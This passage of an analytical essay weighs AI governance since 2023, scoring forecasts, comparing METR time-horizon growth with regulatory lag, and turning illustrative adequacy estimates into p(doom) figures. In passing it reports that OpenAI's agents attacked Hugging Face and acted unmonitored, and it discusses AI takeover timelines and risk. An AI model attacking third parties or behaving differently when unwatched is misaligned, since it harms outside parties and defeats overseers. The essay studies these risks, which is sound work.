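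Yudkowsky conceded slightly more than he had to. He had predicted that no sign would be so clear that everyone agreed on it, and that prediction still stands, since even after the Hugging Face attack the American president called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. But many readers also took the essay to mean that nobody could act on the danger without looking foolish, and that lesson was wrong. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and several heads of AI companies did so by signing a one-sentence statement.

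The revision is otherwise a good example of the procedure. This commenter lowered his estimate for "inattentive", left "adequate" roughly where it was, and said he still worried about catastrophically counter-productive government action, which hasn't clearly happened so far. The failures of 2024 to 2026 were mostly failures to act, which neither this worry nor his other one, that he knew of no useful policies, really covers.

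The first commenter's demand is harder to assess. Being wrong about governments shows that someone is wrong about alignment only if the same habit of thought produced both opinions. Here it partly did, since someone who expected AI to come suddenly out of a basement would also expect governments not to notice.

### Habryka and Soares: a factor of two

*How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* is a dialogue from late 2023 in which Habryka and MIRI's Nate Soares tried to work out how much more hopeful to be. Soares said the odds of success had perhaps doubled, "from ~0% to ~0%", because governments were giving the issue more lip service than he had predicted.

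Soares's revision is an orderly update, even though it sounds like a refusal to learn anything. If his odds had been 1 to 1,000, they would now be 1 to 500. A factor of two is generous for the events of 2023, given that the invented summit declaration had a ratio of only 1.3. Critics who think Soares should be more hopeful have to dispute his starting probability.

Soares said most of his hope came from the possibility that he misunderstood the world in some deep way that made all his errors correlated. That is close to what the commenter above was accusing pessimists of. Say he gave this possibility 5 per cent, and that governments were twice as likely to take notice if it was true than if it was false. Once they took notice in 2023, he should have raised it to nearly 10 per cent. Soares could reply that he wasn't very surprised, and he did say that his expectations had included everything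 from total neglect to governments racing to build AI themselves. Nobody can check this without probabilities written down in advance.

Habryka was more hopeful. He thought governments might slow AI and chip-making down by accident, as they have slowed down many other industries, and that this could add ten years. Soares answered that regulators usually need decades to get from requiring paperwork to imposing an effective ban. He pointed out that the same society holds back new medicines with rules while allowing gain-of-function research. He also expected little from an extra decade, because the previous one had produced so little. He thought the approaches with a real chance, such as enhancing human intelligence, needed three to five decades.

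Habryka and Soares differed on this because they disagreed about the effect of shocks. Habryka hoped that AI would frighten people enough to make them change course. Soares thought a shock helps only a society that is already close to doing the right thing. He argued that countries failed to prepare well for the next pandemic after Covid-19 because they had been so far from good preparation to begin with. He also suspected that people get very few chances to notice that something is wrong, because they stop noticing after they dismiss the first warning or two.

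The summer of 2026 was a fair test of this disagreement, and each man got something right:

- Habryka gave a 35 per cent chance that within two years Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk would all say they wanted regulators to shut them down along with everybody else. They didn't.
- Soares expected company heads to answer "but China", and thought the world was closer to an "international AI speed-limit" than to a real pause. Amodei's essay on pacing, and the support it got from Altman and Musk, came fairly close to that.
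- Soares couldn't recall any team that had backed away from its own project out of fear. OpenAI has since paused training and withheld a finished model. The pauses were short, but they are the sort of event his theory of ignored warnings makes unlikely, and he ought to count them.
- Soares said he would be a little surprised, though not terribly, if governments took the danger seriously by his standards within three years. That period ended in November 2026, and they almost certainly hadn't.

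Habryka had also thought it somewhat likely that the risk from AGI would become a major topic in a presidential debate, but it wasn't one in 2024.

### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one of the book's online supplements, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), they wrote that as of August governments had "yet to muster anything approaching a serious response".

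They attributed this to everybody expecting somebody else to deal with the problem. They had met policymakers who believed that the companies had AI under control, and people in the industry who believed that regulation would fix it. They cited Google's chief executive, who had called the underlying risk "pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as it grew. An adviser had told them in June 2025 that Congress generally didn't believe companies that claimed to be working on superintelligence.

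That last observation was soon out of date. By the autumn of 2026, members of Congress had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and the White House was putting the word in the names of its agencies. The diagnosis has held up better. In September 2026, company heads asked for common rules while the Speaker of the House said Congress couldn't rush.

Whether the main claim was fair depends on what "serious" means. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had taken effect that August, and Britain had been funding a competent testing body since 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares would no doubt call both far too weak. In 2023 Soares openly reserved the right to find governments several levels short of serious, however serious they came to look. He may be correct, but that standard is compatible with any amount of good news. It would be more useful if he listed the levels. He gave one clue in the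 dialogue, where he suggested that people who took the danger seriously would move from announcing when they would pause to explaining what could justify scaling up at all. A government that made developers give such a justification before they trained a larger model would presumably meet at least the first level.

On this reading, Yudkowsky and Soares moved from "inattentive" towards "ineffective", which the evidence supported, and gave almost no weight to "adequate". They deserve more credit for this than they usually get. We can't tell which law or act of enforcement would noticeably raise their estimate.

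### AI as a normal technology

Yudkowsky and Soares also warned that officials might treat AI as a normal technology and refuse to burden it with rules. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, recommends much of what Yudkowsky and Soares feared. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that new abilities may appear quickly in a laboratory, but companies and public bodies take decades to reorganise around a technology. That delay gives ordinary institutions time to adapt through audits, monitoring, liability and security. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures such as restricting who may build powerful models, which they think would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

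This is mostly a claim about how hard the problem is. If they are right, the institutions described so far may be adequate despite their faults, because little depends on getting everything right the first time. The state transparency laws would be about as strong as they need to be, and Congress's delay would matter much less.

The 2026 breaches weaken the argument that slow adoption makes AI safer, without refuting it. Its proponents can say that OpenAI suffered a security failure, found the holes and repaired them, as companies do with other technologies. But AI's slow spread through the economy protects nobody from a model that does harm before its release, as OpenAI's did. The argument needs a separate account of what keeps laboratories safe, and so far the best evidence on that is how OpenAI's agents behaved when the company wasn't monitoring them.

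### Policy forecasts made in advance

Forecasts written down beforehand are free of hindsight, and we can score them. A common method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast gets a penalty of 0, and a forecast of 50 per cent always gets 0.25.

The easy questions have already closed. Manifold's question on whether the United States would make it illegal in 2025 to release models with dangerous capabilities resolved "no". In September 2025, forecasters in Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI moratorium provision* (2025) gave a 5 per cent chance to a federal bill on AI regulation before the new year. By early December, the forecast for a similar question in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was 1 per cent. These forecasters did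 well, but by then it was clear that Congress had nothing ready to pass.

The forecasts for 2026 were harder. On Manifold, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order in 2026?* stood at 26 per cent in May. One new safety requirement on a private developer would be enough for it to resolve yes, provided the requirement depends on the model's general capability. *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* stood at 35 per cent in June. In February, *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law before January 3, 2027?* put the chance of limits on models above a certain size or amount of computing power at 26 per cent, and the chance of greater liability for harm caused by AI at 71 per cent.

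| Forecast | Made | Probability | Result by early December 2026 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: federal bill on AI regulation before 2026 | September 2025 | 5% | Didn't happen | 0.003 |
| Habryka: three company heads ask for a general shutdown within two years | Late 2023 | 35% | Didn't happen | 0.12 |
| Manifold: new federal safety requirement in 2026 | May 2026 | 26% | Open | 0.07 if "no" |
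| Manifold: binding federal rules for models like Mythos 5 in 2026 | June 2026 | 35% | Open | 0.12 if "no" |
| Manifold: Congress limits models by size or computing power | February 2026 | 26% | Open | 0.07 if "no" |
| Manifold: Congress increases liability for AI harm | February 2026 | 71% | Open | 0.50 if "no" |

The four open questions close within weeks. With Congress stalled, all four will probably resolve "no", unless the president issues a binding order or whoever resolves the questions decides that the export controls on Mythos and Fable count. The liability forecast would then score twice as badly as a 50% forecast.

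Only seven people had traded on the question about Mythos and eighteen on the one about Congress, so a single trader could have moved either price. Still, the worst of these misses would come from expecting too much regulation, the opposite of the mistake Barnett described in 2023. Some people who learned from that mistake may have over-corrected.

Forecasters disagree far more about the next few years. In February 2026 Manifold gave an 82 per cent chance to American testing requirements for frontier models by 2028. Five months earlier, Metaculus had given only 35 per cent to a federal mandate for safety checks before 20 January 2029. The wording explains part of the gap, since a state law might satisfy the Manifold question but couldn't satisfy the Metaculus one. The Metaculus deadline is also the day Trump's term ends, so its 35 per cent is largely a forecast of whether he will sign a mandate.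 Someone who expects him to refuse could consistently expect the same institutions to pass one under his successor.

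## Combining the events and what they change about the risk of catastrophe

Few of the events since 2023 were independent, so multiplying all their likelihood ratios would count some of the evidence several times. Grouping events that share a cause and judging each group as a single event is safer. Five groups cover most of the record: the summits and safety institutes, EU law, American law, the companies' commitments, and the response to the breaches of 2026.

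For each cluster, we ask how probable a record about as good as the actual one would be if society were inattentive, ineffective or adequate. The table gives the answers of two imaginary readers, an optimist and a pessimist, who know the same facts and both start from the prior in the first worked example (50, 40 and 10 per cent). All the numbers are illustrative. Each group of three gives the probabilities for an inattentive, ineffective and adequate society, in that order, and the ratio is the probability for an adequate society divided by the probability for an ineffective one.

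| Cluster | Optimist | Ratio | Pessimist | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summits and institutes | 0.1 / 0.4 / 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.1 / 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.8 |
| EU law | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.7 | 1.75 | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 |
| American law | 0.4 / 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 / 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Company commitments | 0.4 / 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Response to the breaches | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.5 |
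| **Posterior** | **2% / 58% / 40%** | **2.8** | **4% / 94% / 2%** | **0.07** |

The ratios stay close to the ones worked out for individual events. For American law, the optimist gets 0.8 by multiplying the ratios for the five events from SB 1047 to the stalemate in Congress. The pessimist thinks an adequate governor would have had an 80 per cent chance of signing SB 1047, which lowers the ratio to about a third. For the breaches, the earlier figures of 1.25 and 0.75 covered only the training pauses and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. The optimist also counts the model that OpenAI shelved, while the pessimist also counts the poor terms OpenAI gave its outside evaluators.

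METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting give both optimists and pessimists new evidence about companies. Anthropic reports regularly on the risk from AI that does AI research. In May 2026, METR reviewed the February report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic then gave METR much deeper access. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Optimists will be impressed that Anthropic invited its critic back, while pessimists will notice that a company may have passed its own warning threshold without knowing.

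### Where the two readers part

Both readers have almost ruled out inattention. They disagree by a factor of 42 about whether the record favours "adequate" or "ineffective". The breaches contribute a factor of 4 to that disagreement, more than any other cluster. American law contributes a factor of 2.4, and the other three clusters contribute between 1.5 and 1.8 each.

We can check this by swapping rows. The optimist's adequacy estimate would fall from 40 to 14 per cent with the pessimist's numbers for the breaches, but only to 22 per cent with the pessimist's numbers for American law. The pessimist's estimate would rise only from 2 to 6 per cent with the optimist's numbers for the breaches, because the other four clusters would still keep it low. An optimist's estimate therefore depends heavily on whether OpenAI's repairs worked, while a pessimist would need good news in several clusters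 to raise theirs much.

The clusters also overlap. Progress in language models is partly behind all five, and Trump's election affected the summits, the American institute and Congress. A crude way to allow for this is to take the square root of every ratio, which amounts to counting the five clusters as two and a half. The optimist's adequacy estimate is then 26 per cent and the pessimist's is 5 per cent, a smaller disagreement than before.

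### Institutional lags and the pace of AI

Most of the evidence in the clusters is about will and technical quality, but an adequate response also has to come in time. Legal scholars have long written about the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, governments can still change its course but don't know its effects. By the time they do, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, most respondents expected AI to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade.

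To compare institutions with AI, we need a measure of how fast AI improves. The most popular is METR's 50 per cent time horizon. METR gives a model tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, measures or estimates how long each takes a human expert, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon is not how long a model can run unattended.

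According to METR, horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The recent pace is faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling every four months, and the essay *METR Time Horizons* gives tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The table shows how much longer the tasks AI can complete would become during lags like those of the past few years.

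| Problem | Response | Lag in months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if it takes 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI admits its agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI announces a training pause | 1 | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| The same | California sues OpenAI | 4 | 1.5× | 2× |
| ChatGPT comes out | Companies make pledges at the White House | 8 | 2.2× | 4× |
| The same | California's SB 53 takes effect | 37 | 39× | 610× |
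| The same | The EU can enforce its rules on general-purpose models | 44 | 78× | 2,000× |
| The same | Congress sets binding safety rules | Over 48, none yet | Over 110× | Over 4,000× |

The factor of 2,000 shouldn't be taken literally, because a trend this steep may not last another four years. The shorter lags are more useful for planning. California took 23 months from introducing SB 1047 to SB 53 taking effect. If the new Congress starts on a law in January 2027 and takes as long, the rules would start in December 2028. A model that can manage 16-hour tasks would need to improve tenfold to manage 160-hour tasks, which is about a month of work. At the faster rate that would take 13 months, so models would get there well before the law took effect. At the slower rate it would take 23 months, about as long as the law.

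### How far to trust the doubling time

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version. A systematic error in these human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current pace, the horizons grow by that factor in about five months, which is far less than the lag before any of the laws. Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, and this untested bias could change the doubling time.

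Time-horizon measurements are least reliable at the top of the range, where they matter now. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it was using in the summer of 2026. In January it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the rest would take. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66. Multiplying the time horizon by the same amount may not always represent the same progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked on the chart.

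METR's tasks also have clear success criteria that a computer can check, unlike most work. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America.

The most direct challenge to the trend comes from figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses METR's trend and a general index of AI ability to reconstruct a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. OpenAI's own figure at that success rate is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. It also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implies. Naam's critics suggest that some of OpenAI's real tasks may be impossible. If more than a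 fifth were, no model could reach 80 per cent. But if Naam is even half right about the growth rate, governments have considerably more time than the last column of the table implies.

Other evidence suggests they have less. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that in October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI help with the research. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, though it has little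 confidence in this.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but the redactions mean that a legislator who wants to know how much time there is has to rely on METR's judgement. Doubling the four-month rate because of METR's report would also be a mistake, since the faster doubling and the speed-up at Anthropic probably reflect some of the same progress.

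### When the right response comes too late

Under the definition used here, a response that comes too late is ineffective, even if the same measures would have worked earlier.

A lag does harm only if the danger arrives before it ends. The EU took 44 months to get enforceable powers, but no catastrophe happened in the meantime, so those powers may still have come before the worst dangers. Nobody knows how long a task a model must be able to complete before it becomes a catastrophic danger. Some researchers think there is very little time. Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, as Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. If he is right, hardly any new law could take effect soon enough, and the useful measures would be ones that companies or presidents can take in weeks.

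Even rules that arrive on time can be out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month while major laws take years, and gives computing thresholds as an example. The EU, California and New York rely on thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. But developers can now get more out of a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which these thresholds don't count.

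One remedy is to write rules that specify the response in advance. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper on robots and other AI with physical bodies, recommends duties that change when a measured indicator passes a set level. Frontier safety frameworks already work roughly this way. The paper also proposes recording how long reports take to arrive and how long institutions take to act on them.

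A trigger still needs somebody to notice that the model has crossed it. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, 113 days later, and at the current pace AI's task length nearly doubles in that time. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that when AI helps to build its successor, each generation leaves less time to check that the next one is safe. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself repeatedly.)

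The alternative is to slow the technology down. Pausing for a year gives institutions as much extra time as passing a law a year sooner. OpenAI went from admission to announcement in 28 days, which shows that a company can start a pause quickly, but it is much less certain how long a company can keep one going.

### From adequacy to p(doom)

To get from an adequacy estimate to p(doom), we need to say how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that it is easy, a 40 per cent chance that it is of middling difficulty and a 30 per cent chance that it is hard. The table gives an invented probability of catastrophe for each combination of difficulty and response.

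| Difficulty | Probability | Inattentive | Ineffective | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Middling | 40% | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| Hard | 30% | 95% | 93% | 60% |
| **Weighted average** | | **58%** | **49%** | **23%** |

If alignment is easy, ordinary engineering solves it and even an inattentive society usually survives. The hard row is for people who agree with Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, which calls alignment "lethally difficult" with current techniques. In that row, even an adequate society fails more often than not.

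We calculate someone's p(doom) by multiplying each weighted average by the probability they give that kind of society, then adding the results. The prior of 50, 40 and 10 per cent gives 51 per cent. The declaration and the dropped pledge in the first worked example changed those probabilities to 14, 78 and 8 per cent, which gives 48 per cent. P(doom) fell by only 3 points even though the probability of inattention fell by 36.

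The reason is that nearly all of that probability went to "ineffective", which is only about 9 points safer than "inattentive". Noticing the danger without acting on it well saves 20 points if the problem is middling and only 2 if it is easy or hard. Going from an ineffective to an adequate response helps much more. It cuts the risk by 40 points if the problem is middling, by 33 if it is hard and by 1 if it is easy. (The 33 depends on the generous assumption that an adequate society survives a hard problem 40 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky would presumably put this much lower.)

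The optimist's p(doom) comes to 38 per cent and the pessimist's to 49. Three years of events moved the pessimist's estimate only 2 points from the prior, because the good news about attention nearly offset the bad news about everything else.

Changing the chances assigned to each level of difficulty has a much larger effect. In the next table, the first person puts the chances of easy, middling and hard difficulty at 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the last person puts them at 10, 30 and 60 per cent.

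| View of the problem | p(doom) with the optimist's reading | p(doom) with the pessimist's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Probably easy | 20% | 26% |
| Evenly spread, as above | 38% | 49% |
| Probably hard | 58% | 71% |

Two people who share the pessimist's view of every summit, law and pledge could still put the risk of catastrophe 45 points apart, at 26 and 71 per cent, because they view the problem differently. The optimist and the pessimist disagree about all five clusters of events, but their estimates are only about 10 points apart if they share the middle view of the problem.

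The record would matter much more to someone who was certain that the problem is middling. With that one change, the prior gives a p(doom) of 56 per cent, the pessimist's reading 50 and the optimist's 34. A piece of tested performance with a ratio of 10, such as a safety institute finding a serious danger and getting the release stopped, would then lower the optimist's p(doom) from 34 to 15 per cent, but the pessimist's only from 50 to 45, because even a ratio of 10 leaves an adequacy estimate of 2 per cent low.

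Some researchers hold a view close to this. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent in his best case and 75 per cent when hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort to prevent it. His intermediate estimates range from 10 to 70 per cent, so someone with similar estimates has reason to follow policy news closely.

The optimist's 38 per cent also assumes that the 40 per cent adequacy estimate covers only measures that arrive in time. The five clusters provide little evidence for or against that assumption. If half of the 40 per cent were for good measures taken too late, that half would count as "ineffective", and the optimist's p(doom) would be 44 per cent, about midway between the original figure and the pessimist's.
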